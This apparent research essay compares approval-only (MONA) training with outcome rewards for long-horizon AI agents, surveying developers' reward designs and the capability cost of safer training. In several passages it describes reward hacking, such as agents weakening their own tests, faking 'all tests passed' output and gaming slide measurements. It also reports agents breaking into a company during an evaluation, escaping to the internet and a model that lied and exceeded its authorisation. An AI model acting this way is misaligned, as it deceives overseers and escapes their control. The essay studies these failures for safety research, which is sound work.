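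In another example, an agent is looking for ways to make cheaper LiDAR, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. It reports that it isn't sure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for some laser pulses, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The purchase makes sense only if the agent really doesn't know the rule. But training has taught the agent to write whatever auditors rate highly, so its report is weak evidence that it doesn't know.

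The auditor can ask whether she would be uncertain in the agent's place, but the agent may have worked out something she hasn't, or be confused about something she finds obvious. Training will therefore favour inquiries that look informative to the auditor, even if they don't resolve the agent's confusion. Byrnes accepts that developers could solve this problem if they could read a model's uncertainty from its internal workings, but he assumes they can't. The loss of capability could be large, because a long project involves many decisions about what to look up, measure or ask.

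Byrnes's third argument is that some steps work for reasons people don't understand. An auditor can't reward a step for a reason she doesn't see, even if she knows everything about the project's history. His example is a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, discussed below.

### How much depends on the kind of agent

Byrnes thought that the method would give up little capability in 2023, and might give up none or even add some, because the AI systems of the time weren't very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. Agents have improved at both since then, so his estimate may no longer hold.

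His high estimate was for future systems that learn somewhat as a human brain does over a lifetime. One part of such a system chooses actions, another predicts how well things will go, and both rely on a learned model of the world. He warned that his argument might not apply to AI built from language models, and that he might have missed good counterarguments.

An auditor's approval is a more reliable sign that a proposal is useful when more of the agent's proposals are useful to begin with. Suppose an auditor approves every useful proposal and 1% of useless ones. If only one proposal in 1,000 is useful, about 91% of the approved proposals will be useless, and training has no way to separate them from the useful ones. If half the proposals are useful, 99% of the approved ones will be useful. Language models learn a great deal from human text before any reinforcement learning, so they are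 closer to the second case on many tasks, but they will be closer to the first on tasks that nobody has written about.

The usefulness of chatbots is some evidence that approval can work. Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings, is already close to MONA because it usually optimises one response at a time. But a rater can read a whole response before judging it, whereas the value of the email to the bolt supplier depends on months of other work.

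### Judging is often easier than proposing

Lindner's main reply is that people can recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had. When he advises students, he often reads research proposals that he thinks someone should definitely carry out but that he would never have come up with himself. An agent trained on his judgements could therefore become much better at research than he is, and better still if stronger researchers did the judging.

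Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim. Suppose the approval for each step is the overseer's exact chance of success if they took over from that point. An agent that always takes the step with the highest score will do at least as well as the overseer would alone, because the overseer's own choice is always among the options. If the overseer alone would complete 50% of 40-step repairs, and at every step the agent finds an option 1 percentage point better than the overseer's choice, these gains add up and the agent will complete 90%.

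The MONA paper also proves that if the forecasts come from the best possible policy, MONA learns a policy that is just as good. Looking only one step ahead therefore doesn't reduce capability in itself, and any loss comes from flaws in the overseer's forecasts.

Those flaws can greatly reduce capability, though, because errors add up just as improvements do. If each forecast can be wrong by 1 point in either direction, the agent may choose a step that is 2 points worse than the overseer's own choice. In the worst case, 40 such steps would wipe out the overseer's entire 50%. Errors will rarely combine that badly, but training favours steps that the overseer overrates.

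Lindner's example also leaves part of Byrnes's objection unanswered. A research proposal explains its own background and comes from a student who wants the project to work, whereas a question about bolts halfway through a design has neither advantage. Lindner hopes that MONA can produce agents good enough for work such as automated alignment research, with much less risk, but he does not claim that it can match the best results of outcome training with a well-specified reward.

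MONA may also save some training effort. Lindner told Filan that in some experiments it helped agents find good early steps, so they spent more of their later exploration in promising situations. But collecting approval is expensive, and he did not claim MONA was cheaper overall.

### Giving the judge more to go on

The bolt example is less worrying if the judge can see what the agent has seen. Most current language-model agents don't change their weights during a task, so what they learn about a project is in their transcript and notes. A second copy of the model could read the same material before judging the email. In the LiDAR purchase, an auditor could ask the copy for the legal limit ten times. If the answers differ, the agent is probably uncertain too.

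This works less well for the systems Byrnes had in mind, which would keep learning during a project and store what they learned in their weights. A copy may also share the agent's blind spots, so that both are confident of the same wrong answer. If the human overseer accepts the copy's verdict without understanding it, she no longer knows why a step is good. Byrnes expects AI help to reduce the problem of steps whose reasons are obscure, but not to remove it.

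Rohin Shah, another of MONA's developers, would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each step when an agent operates a computer. An agent booking a restaurant table might click "Menu" when it should click "Book". A careless overseer could approve the click, but after seeing the menu would prefer that the agent go back. Shah expects this to produce a somewhat inefficient but still useful agent. He takes no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

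Letting the overseer see the immediate result is consistent with the theorem about control incentives, which already allows the agent an incentive to affect that result. It conflicts somewhat with Farquhar and colleagues' advice that approval shouldn't depend on observed consequences, so a developer would need to define "immediate" strictly. The agent could still make the result misleading, for instance with a command that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests.

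It also helps less when a step's value becomes clear only later. The overseer of the aircraft project would see the sent email but not the supplier's reply. The overseer of the LiDAR project would see the safety standard but wouldn't know whether the agent had needed it.

### Was move 37 beyond human judgement?

In 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Human experts would not have played its 37th move in the second game. Farquhar and colleagues say that the move baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder. They say such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. Byrnes also uses it as an example of a good action that approval-only training would rule out.

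Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts that it is a good example. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo made the move. When he returned, he thought hard about it and did not treat it as a mistake. Commentators found it unusual but seemed to understand it, at least in part, once they saw it. Modern Go programs also rate it as correct, unlike some of AlphaGo's other strange moves. This supports Lindner's view that people can recognise ideas they wouldn't have had.

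But for MONA to teach move 37, the overseer must rate it above the alternatives, not just find it acceptable. Filan acknowledges that observers did not understand why it was the best move available. If an overseer gives it a 51% chance of winning and a conventional move 52%, training will favour the conventional move. Filan thinks that a top professional in 2016 might have rated move 37 highly, but that a good amateur would not have. Lindner suggests that a team of experts could debate such a move before rating it.

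Filan thinks some of the opening moves AI programs discovered in Go are better examples. People couldn't see why these moves worked until they had played out about ten more moves, in games that typically last about 200. An overseer who could explore continuations might therefore recognise that many moves that look wrong at first are good. Exploring continuations is easy in Go because everyone knows the rules, but an aircraft designer has no equivalent way to work out how a supplier will respond to the next ten emails.

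Surprising strategies also look safer in Go than they are elsewhere, because Go's rules define winning exactly. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy that people don't understand might be brilliant or might exploit the reward, and people can't always tell which. MONA gives up the brilliant strategies to avoid the exploits.

### A Go program with an amateur judge

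Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much capability this kind of training gives up. A researcher would take a Go program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, a good player but much weaker than a professional, and use its estimates of who is winning as the approval for training a second program. The researcher could then measure how much stronger the second program became than the first.

Lindner called this a great proposal and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo now make it easier. Filan expected it to need a lot of computing power but thought a graduate student could do it. A search found no published attempt.

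In the simplest version, with a fixed judge and a horizon of one move, a perfectly trained program would always choose the move that led to the position the judge rated highest. A Go board has 361 points, so a computer can find that move by checking every legal option. A researcher could therefore measure how well the program would play before training it. The program might even be weaker than the judge's normal play, because choosing the highest of many estimates tends to favor positions that the judge overrates.

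The more informative versions would let the judge look some way ahead, as Filan also suggested, or let the new program optimise over several moves. If ten moves of lookahead removed most of the gap between this program and one trained on wins, that would suggest short-sighted approval gives up little capability in Go. If the gap stayed large, Byrnes's third argument would look much stronger.

Experiments in Go can't test his other two arguments. Both players can see everything that matters about the position, so an auditor doesn't miss any context and the program never has to decide what information is worth gathering. Even if such training gave up little capability in Go, it might give up much more on an aircraft project.

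### How long should a step be?

Developers can recover some capability by letting the agent do more before anyone scores it. For a research task that would take a day, Lindner suggests letting the agent work for perhaps an hour, then asking whether it has a good approach. Shah similarly suggests that a step in computer use might contain 100 clicks rather than just one.

Longer steps partly answer the LiDAR objection. If the agent reads the safety standard and revises its design within the same step, the overseer can judge the revised design. Reading the standard then earns credit if it improves the design, and the overseer doesn't need to know whether the agent was uncertain. The objection still applies to information that becomes useful only in a later step.

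Developers can also gain capability by keeping the steps short and lengthening the optimisation horizon, so that rewards from more of the later steps count towards each action. The table shows four settings for an agent that works for eight hours and issues a command every 30 seconds, or 960 commands.

| Step and horizon | Times the overseer scores the work | What the overseer judges | Hacks that training can reinforce |
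|---|---|---|---|
| One-command steps, horizon of one | 960 | Whether each command will help | Hacks within one command |
| One-hour steps, horizon of one | 8 | An hour's work and where it is likely to lead | Hacks that pay off within the same hour |
| One-command steps, horizon of 120 | 960 | The prospects about an hour after each command | Hacks that pay off within about an hour |
| The whole session | 1 | The finished work | Any hack that pays off by the end |

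If an agent runs 120 commands an hour and each command counts as a step, an overseer who spent a minute on each would need 16 hours to judge an eight-hour session. If each step were an hour of work instead, the overseer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in two hours. But all 120 commands in an hour might then receive the same score, so the credit-assignment problem would return on a smaller scale.

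A limited horizon is stricter than ordinary discounting. With a discount of 0.95 per step, a reward 40 steps away still counts for about 13% of its value, whereas a reward beyond the horizon counts for nothing. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that later rewards can have an indirect effect when the horizon is longer than one step. With a horizon of three steps, the reward at step 5 doesn't count towards step 1, but it does count towards step 3, and the agent's behaviour at step 3 affects the rewards that count towards step 1. They expect this effect to be milder than ordinary long-term optimisation, but hard to predict.

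The best setting also depends on the overseer. Lindner recalled that in the grid-world runs with noisy forecasts, the safe range of horizons was roughly 5 to 15 moves and shrank as the forecasts got worse. He expects consistent biases to cause more trouble than random noise.

Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. Developers would have to estimate that length by thinking through possible threats and testing how well their overseers judge steps of different lengths. The safe length depends on what the agent can access. An agent with control of a company's live database could do serious damage with one command, while an agent working on a sealed copy might be safe for hours.

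In the proposal that Byrnes assessed, a step lasts until the agent proposes to do something outside its sealed environment. The whole DeepChem repair could then be a single step, with an auditor judging the finished change before anyone uses it. This would protect against an agent that gradually learned to seek influence in the outside world, but not against one that learned to weaken its own tests during the repair. The developer would need shorter steps to prevent that.

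The choice gets harder as agents become more capable, because they can do more in an hour and the longest safe step therefore gets shorter. Farquhar and colleagues say this could become a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems. Shorter steps make Byrnes's objections more serious, because more of the agent's useful information and plans then extend beyond the step the overseer is judging.

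## Which rewards have developers used since 2024, and why?

The AI companies that have described their agent training in detail mostly reward the result. This largely spares them from deciding how long a step is, how far ahead to optimise and who judges, as developers who use approval-only training must. Some also score steps, usually to correct habits such as malformed commands or to restore skills that earlier training had damaged. The companies' stated reasons are performance, stability and cost rather than safety.

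### Choosing among solutions and training on steps

Interest in step rewards for language models grew out of work on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that outcome supervision produced about as many correct answers as process supervision with fewer labels. Correct reasoning also required either feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best results reduced wrong answers on grade-school problems from 16.8%, the best earlier system's rate, to 12.7%. Among correct answers, the share with flawed reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Part of that improvement came from generating many solutions to each problem and using a reward model to select one.

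In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used scoring models only to choose among solutions, generating 1,860 for each competition problem. A model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap.

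A judge that is good at choosing the best of several solutions may still be a poor source of training rewards. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains an oddity that makes the judge give it full marks. A developer choosing among 100 solutions will encounter the oddity on about 1% of problems, and one choosing among 1,860 will encounter it on about 17%. Choosing doesn't change the model that writes the solutions, so the oddity remains equally rare in its output. In training, however, the oddity earns a high reward the first time it appears, so the model produces it more often after each update.

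### The turn to final answers

According to Zhang, reinforcement learning for language models in 2022 and 2023 mostly meant training on human preferences, with a learned reward model scoring replies of around 500 tokens. The best-known example of a different approach was R1, released in January 2025, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO and a simple check of whether the final answer was right. R1's solutions to one set of competition problems average about 23,000 tokens, so a single right-or-wrong score covers a very long piece of reasoning.

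DeepSeek also tried process reward models, and its R1 report gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to separate from one another. Second, intermediate steps are hard to check, because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling could not be scaled up. Third, using a learned reward model encourages reward hacking, and retraining that model takes more computation and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered these models useful for ranking finished solutions or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

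These reasons apply less well to agents than to mathematics. An agent's commands provide natural step boundaries, and a program can recognise some bad steps with certainty, such as a command that the environment can't execute. The worry about hacking also applies to learned judges of final answers, which DeepSeek avoided in R1's reasoning training for that reason. DeepSeek could do without them because a program can compare a mathematical answer with a reference, an option that a developer training an agent to write reports doesn't have.

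Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its Kimi k1.5 model in the same month. It also trained the model on final answers, without a process reward model or a network that predicts how an attempt will turn out. Its reasoning would apply even if each step could be judged perfectly. Suppose a model makes a mistake halfway through a problem, notices it, and still reaches the right answer. Scoring each step by whether it improved the chance of solving this problem would penalise the mistake. An outcome reward reinforces the whole pattern of trying something, seeing that it fails and recovering, which Moonshot wanted the model to learn because it helps on harder problems.

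The argument is plausible for reasoning, where a mistake only adds some text. It is weaker for an agent that can delete files or send emails. A step judge could also reward the recovery without rewarding the mistake, though the model would then have fewer mistakes to practise recovering from.

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, criticised both kinds of reward in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. With outcome rewards, he said, a model may make hundreds of attempts at a problem, and training then reinforces everything in the successful ones, including the mistaken steps. A person would instead review a solution and work out which parts had helped. But he didn't think that language-model judges could simply do this, because a model trained against such a judge will learn to produce bad answers that the judge scores highly. He described a training run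 in which the reward suddenly rose to its maximum because the solutions had begun to trail off into nonsense that the judge scored as perfect. Developers can add such cases to the judge's training, but he expected that there would always be more.

### MiniMax's penalties along the way

Sessions became much longer when developers moved from mathematics to agents. Zhang cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. MiniMax, a Chinese company, trained its M2.5 model on sessions of up to 200,000 tokens. *Forge* (2026), MiniMax's account of its training system, says that a single outcome can depend on thousands of actions in sessions this long. How much each command contributed to the outcome is then so uncertain that the updates become noisy and training becomes unstable.

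MiniMax responded by adding two rewards to the one for completing the task. The process reward covers behaviour during the session, for example by penalising the agent for mixing languages or for certain errors in calling tools. The speed reward depends on how long the session took compared with a reference time, so the agent gains by running several tools at once. The reward at step t is then

r_t = α × (process reward) + β × (speed reward) + (task reward),

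where α and β set how much the additions count.

As is usual, the trainer credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so a step isn't penalized for earlier errors. Suppose an agent is penalized 0.1 for a malformed tool call at step 12 of the DeepChem repair, then receives a reward of 1 when the repair passes its tests. Leaving out the speed reward, steps 1 to 12 each get 0.9 and steps 13 to 40 each get 1. If the trainer gave every step the session's total, all 40 would get 0.9.

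As the example shows, this does little for credit assignment in the usual sense. Every step still gets the same 1 point for passing the tests. Only the penalty for the tool error is assigned more precisely, and steps 1 to 11 still share it even though the error happened later. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, presents MiniMax's process reward as a response to the missing intermediate signals that Karpathy complained about. That seems generous, since penalizing malformed commands doesn't identify which well-formed commands were useful.

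The process reward is still an example of judging steps directly at a large scale. The agent can be penalised for a malformed call whether or not the session succeeds. Later rewards, including the task reward, also count towards earlier steps, so this isn't approval-only training.

MiniMax doesn't report how much the process reward contributed to M2.5's performance. Readers can't infer this from the benchmark scores, because MiniMax also trained the model on more than 100,000 different environments and agent programs, changed how it scheduled attempts, and mixed several kinds of task in each stage.

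### How Z.ai trained GLM-5

Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, relied more heavily on outcomes. *GLM-5* (2026) describes several stages of training, in which the model attempted each reasoning problem 32 times and a checker or judge model marked each result right or wrong. For agent tasks, each session earned one reward, which the trainer compared with the average for its group of sessions. These tasks included software repairs in more than 10,000 prepared environments, work in a computer terminal, and questions that required several searches.

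Z.ai dealt with sparse rewards mainly by choosing which tasks to train on and how many attempts to make at each. It selected mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. Larger groups therefore let a developer train on harder problems without scoring any steps, though going from eight to 32 quadruples the number of attempts needed for each update.

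Z.ai let the agent keep generating sessions while training continued on other processors, so that processors wouldn't sit idle during long sessions. But the model may then change several times before a long session ends, so the session's reward partly reflects decisions made by an older version. Z.ai discarded sessions from versions that were too far out of date. It also excluded sessions that failed because the environment crashed, since training on them would penalize steps that hadn't caused the crash.

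MiniMax had the same difficulty. It also found that when it trained on whichever sessions finished first, the early updates used mostly short, easy tasks, and the hard ones piled up later. It therefore let the trainer take finished sessions only from a limited stretch of the queue, such as the next 30%. The company says that calculating the shared openings of transcripts only once made training up to 40 times faster. This speeds up the calculation of updates but doesn't reduce the number of sessions an agent needs for each success. Still, such engineering makes learning from outcomes more efficient, which reduces the advantage that step rewards could offer.

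GLM-5's training uses information about steps in two other places. The first is before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate recorded sessions, some of which contained mistakes. Z.ai kept the mistakes in the transcripts but did not train the model to reproduce them. If a recorded agent edited the wrong DeepChem file and later undid the change, GLM-5 would learn to undo such an edit but not to make it. This answers part of Moonshot's objection, because the model still trains on examples of recovery. Like direct step judgement, the method requires someone or something to identify the faulty steps, but the judgement determines what the model imitates and no step earns a reward.

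The other place is the last stage of training, where Z.ai used saved copies of the model from earlier stages as teachers. It did this because teaching a model one kind of skill after another tends to damage the earlier skills. The model wrote a response and a teacher scored every token, as in other on-policy distillation. These scores replaced the usual comparison between attempts, so the trainer needed only one attempt per problem instead of 32, and it did not use that attempt's final result.

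This stage closely resembles approval-only training because each token is updated on its own score, no later score is passed back, and the teacher doesn't see how the response ends. But the teachers had learned from rewards for finished work. If a teacher had learned to write weak tests because they are easy to pass, it would give high scores to the commands that write them, and the student would learn to do the same without ever earning a reward for it. Distillation can therefore pass on a multi-step hack that this stage gives the student no incentive to discover.

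### Results that no program can check

Much of the work that companies want from agents doesn't come with tests, and for this work developers have mostly found ways to grade the finished product. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on a later model, combines verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model uses to evaluate its own outputs, which extends training to open-ended tasks. The later *GLM-5* uses three kinds of scorer for general conversation and writing. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that return a single score are consistent, but a model in training can exploit superficial features that they reward. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Z.ai combined all three to offset the weaknesses of each.

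Z.ai's work on presentation slides shows that an agent can exploit even a detailed reward for a finished product. The outcome reward covered properties of the page's code, the measurements of the page once displayed, and visual features such as unusual blank areas. The agent learned to satisfy the measurements by cutting off text that didn't fit and by manipulating the spacing, so hacking occurred without a learned judge to exploit. Z.ai fixed the program that displayed the pages so that these tricks no longer worked. After all the training, the share of pages with the correct proportions had risen from 40% to 92%, and human evaluators preferred the new model's slides to those of GLM-4.5 in 67.5% of comparisons.

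Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an intermediate case. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that developers of these agents are moving from hand-written rules about an action's format to checks of what the action changed. A program can check whether the web address changed, a form field was filled in or a database has a new record. Such checks work for intermediate states as well as final ones, so they could supply step rewards without a judge. The survey describes the ideal reward as a final verdict plus a dense bonus for progress, but warns that the bonus is notoriously difficult to design because overly dense rewards lead to reward hacking.

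MiniMax has gone a little further in evaluating the process itself. To select examples for its model to imitate on office tasks whose results a machine can't verify, the company collects several attempts and compares the finished documents as well as the reasoning and actions that produced them. It compares whole sessions without identifying which steps were good, but a session that produced an acceptable report carelessly can rank below a more careful one.

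### Sorting the signals

The table places these signals in the terms used for the three kinds of process supervision.

| Developer and stage | What receives a score | Kind of supervision | Does the task's result count in the same stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | The final answer | Outcome supervision | Yes |
| MiniMax M2.5, agents | Language mixing and tool errors | Direct step judgement, with later rewards passed back | Yes |
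| GLM-5, reasoning and agents | The final answer or the whole session | Outcome supervision | Yes |
| GLM-5, imitation | Faulty parts of a session, which training skips | Closest to direct step judgement | No reward is used |
| GLM-5, last stage | Every token, by an earlier copy of the model | Direct step judgement by teachers that learned from outcomes | No |
| Kimi K2, open-ended tasks | The model's own output, against a rubric | Outcome supervision | The output is what the rubric grades |

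The table includes no approval-only training and, more surprisingly, no outcome-derived step credit of the kind that GiGPO and iStar provide. That approach fits developers' stated aims, needs no human labels and has been heavily researched. Zhang counts 56 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a credit-assignment method, 31 of them for agents or for agents and reasoning together. *The Horizon Gap* concludes from 1,547 papers that researchers are responding to long tasks by creating denser signals. But it also says that its collection under-represents industrial work that companies don't publish as papers, so it is better evidence of what researchers study than of what developers use.

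The gap may reflect a delay, since GiGPO dates from 2025 and MiniMax and Z.ai published their accounts in February 2026. It may also reflect the size of the benefit, since most of the published gains came from small models in simple environments. A company that can make 32 attempts at each problem may see little reason to complicate its training for a gain of a few points.

### Do developers add step signals only when they raise performance?

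MiniMax added a process reward because outcomes alone gave noisy updates, and it kept the reward for completing the task. This case best fits the hypothesis that developers adopt step signals wherever these raise performance and keep the outcome reward alongside them. But MiniMax's account includes no run without the process reward, so it shows only that the company expected the process reward to help.

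GLM-5's last stage is a partial exception, because token scores replace the outcome reward. Z.ai had already used outcomes to train the teachers, so the stage preserves the gains from outcome training and isn't an alternative to it. The hypothesis therefore holds for training as a whole, but not for each stage. Z.ai's description of the stage doesn't compare the result with a model that skipped it either.

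DeepSeek's R1 is a clearer case against the hypothesis. Its reasoning tended to switch between languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. The company's own comparison showed that the reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. The reward was for how the model reasoned rather than whether it was right, though the model received it for a whole response and not for each step. Because the loss in performance was small and customers put some value on readable reasoning, the example doesn't show that a developer would give up much performance for safety.

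Developers seem to score the process when they care about something the outcome reward doesn't measure. For example, a software repair can pass its tests even if the agent mixed languages in its reasoning, took an hour, or sent malformed commands along the way. R1's language reward and MiniMax's two additions address properties like these, while GLM-5's teachers help preserve skills that the latest stage of training doesn't test. None of these signals is designed to distinguish a good line of investigation from a bad one, which process supervision would have to do to replace outcome rewards on long tasks.

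This also explains why the signals are simple. A program can detect a malformed command or a change of language with few mistakes, so these rewards largely avoid the problem Karpathy described. They can still distort behaviour. If each malformed command lowers the reward by 0.05 and an agent gets one command in ten wrong, it loses an average of 0.2 over a 40-step repair. It can reduce that loss by writing better commands or by running fewer. An agent that skips useful checks to avoid penalties gets worse at the task, but training should discourage it from skipping many as long as the reward for passing the tests is much larger than the penalties.

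### What the published accounts leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the rewards they use in training. Nearly everything above comes from Chinese companies that release their models' weights, and these companies may not be representative. A company with more money could pay experts to judge steps, or could run a strong model as a judge throughout training. It might also have less use for these judgments if its models already succeed more often.

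OpenAI has revealed that a bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded superficial use of web tools. So at some point the training rewarded something about how the model worked as well as what it produced, perhaps by accident. This doesn't show whether OpenAI scores individual steps on purpose.

Comparing the models doesn't settle the matter. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5 was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at finding information in large collections of code, scoring 65.6% against 64.5%. On chains of changes where each builds on the one before, GLM-5 scored 52.3% and Claude 61.6%. Anthropic having better training signals for long tasks could explain this gap, but so could better training data, a larger model or more computing power.

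Practice may also be changing quickly. *Kimi K3* (2026), which Moonshot published in July, describes a model that can take in a million tokens at once, five times as many as in the longest sessions in MiniMax's February account. If developers use that capacity for longer tasks and still give one reward at the end, each reward will cover several times as many decisions.

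## Would developers accept a capability cost?

Nobody has measured how much capability agents would lose if developers trained them only on approval. Even a small loss could matter to a company whose competitors keep rewarding results. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training or releases for safety reasons, which shows that they will give up some time, but not whether they would accept models that stay weaker.

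### The pull of a single metric

In its 2022 post, Ought called outcome optimisation an "attractor", a state that systems tend to fall into. Suppose a company builds a literature-review tool from separate parts that search, extract findings and summarise, and trains each part to do its own job well. If the company also tracks how highly users rate the finished reviews, it can almost always raise that rating by training all the parts together to increase it. After enough of this training, the search part may return whatever leads to highly rated reviews, and nobody can check it on its own any more. Each round of training raises the rating, so the company has no obvious point at which to stop.

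Ought imagined that an advanced process-based system could resist this pull by reviewing proposed changes to itself and rejecting any that blurred the roles of its parts. But Ought admitted that this would protect only individual systems, since a competitor could still build one without the safeguard.

Past results also seemed to favour training on outcomes. In computer vision and language processing, researchers had replaced structured systems with ones trained end to end, and nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their researchers preferred outcomes even where these worked worse. If so, some of the preference is habit, and a few impressive results from process supervision might change it.

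Ought was nevertheless fairly hopeful. If early advanced AI caused trouble, Ought expected people to see the advantages of supervising process and switch to it for the most important and high-stakes uses, as long as the methods were good enough by then. This doesn't require the whole industry to change. A developer could use approval-only training for an agent that does alignment research and keep outcome rewards for one that writes advertisements. Only a few products would then lose capability, though the developer would have to pay for a second training run.

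### Why hadn't companies adopted it already?

When MONA came out in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked its developers why companies weren't already using the method if it produced capable agents. It seemed to him like a very scalable way to train an agent to use a computer.

Rohin Shah said he couldn't easily speculate in public because he works at one of these companies. But he thought every AI lab was inefficient enough that he could suggest improvements, even if its only goal was capability. A lab might therefore not use a good method because it hadn't got round to it. That was a reasonable explanation when the method was new. Nearly two years later, the lack of any public adoption is slightly stronger evidence against MONA, though we don't know whether companies tried it and found it weak or never tried it.

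Shah also thought developers probably shouldn't use MONA yet, because he saw little serious reward hacking at the time, let alone the multi-step kind. A developer would be giving up reward to prevent a problem it didn't have.

Shah's first premise now looks much weaker than it did. Agents often cheat on automated tests, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. But there is still little evidence on multi-step hacking. Cheating on a test often takes a single step, which MONA doesn't prevent. The break-in shows that agents will exceed their instructions, but it isn't by itself evidence that training had rewarded a long plan to do so.

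The method also isn't ready for large-scale use. MONA's developers tried more realistic tasks early in the project, but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected this to be easier by the time they published, but most of the team had moved on to other work. In 2026, a company worried about its agents could add monitoring or isolate its computers using methods it already understood, but it had no tested way to train a 40-step software agent on approval alone.

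### Methods that pay for themselves

Developers wouldn't need to sacrifice anything if a safer method also made their models better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for such methods, because competition to build more capable AI is unlikely to stop. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes models less toxic and much more useful. The leading labs all adopted it, probably because they couldn't compete without it.

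The essay quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that this kind of training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. An experiment on a small model can therefore show a loss of capability where a larger model would show a gain. MONA's results call for caution too, since its language-model experiments used a small model.

The essay also cites OpenAI's o1 as evidence that rewarding each step improves both capability and safety. This evidence is much weaker, because the claim about how OpenAI rewarded o1 is the essay's own.

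Some readers objected to the idea of a negative cost. One argued that human feedback improves models because raters reward helpfulness, and that telling raters to ignore harm might improve performance further. If so, the safety part of the feedback would still reduce performance, but the gains from the helpfulness part would hide the loss. Another pointed out that if a lab knows a cheaper way to get the same improvement, spending the money on alignment is still a sacrifice.

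The first objection applies to step rewards. A developer could adopt outcome-derived step credit such as GiGPO for commercial reasons alone, but the safety argument doesn't cover it. A capability gain from direct judgement is more plausible where outcomes arrive late or never, as with an agent that chooses job candidates. A developer there might adopt step judgements simply to get a working product. The developer would still have to decide separately not to pass later scores back to earlier steps, and that decision could reduce capability.

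### What a small handicap would mean

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Suppose the best score rises by about 15 points a year, and a safer training method leaves all of one developer's models 2 points lower than they would otherwise be. The handicap is equivalent to a delay of

2 / 15 × 52 ≈ 7 weeks.

This is arithmetic on an assumed cost. It says nothing about the real cost of MONA, which could be much larger or even negative.

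Seven weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would keep about six weeks of it, while one with a one-month lead would fall nearly three weeks behind. Amodei also says that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A seven-week delay would use up between a seventh and a little over a quarter of a lead that size, so it would matter most in the competition between US companies.

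Assuming a constant handicap is also fairly favourable to the method. If it instead slowed a developer's progress by 10%, the gap would be 1.5 points after one year and 4.5 after three, equivalent to about 16 weeks of progress. The loss could also be larger on long tasks than on average across many benchmarks. Long tasks are where the method would have the most trouble if Byrnes is right, and they may be the tasks customers will pay the most for.

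### What developers gave up in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost" in strengthening its safeguards. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

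Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, putting off pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, and said no incident had prompted it. Pretraining is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for part of the delay.

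One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed its computers for later stages anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers was a sacrifice in itself. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because they don't know what schedule Anthropic would otherwise have followed.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came closer to giving up capability. The model was due in October, and Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. These safety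 problems are also product defects, so the decision may have made commercial sense as well.

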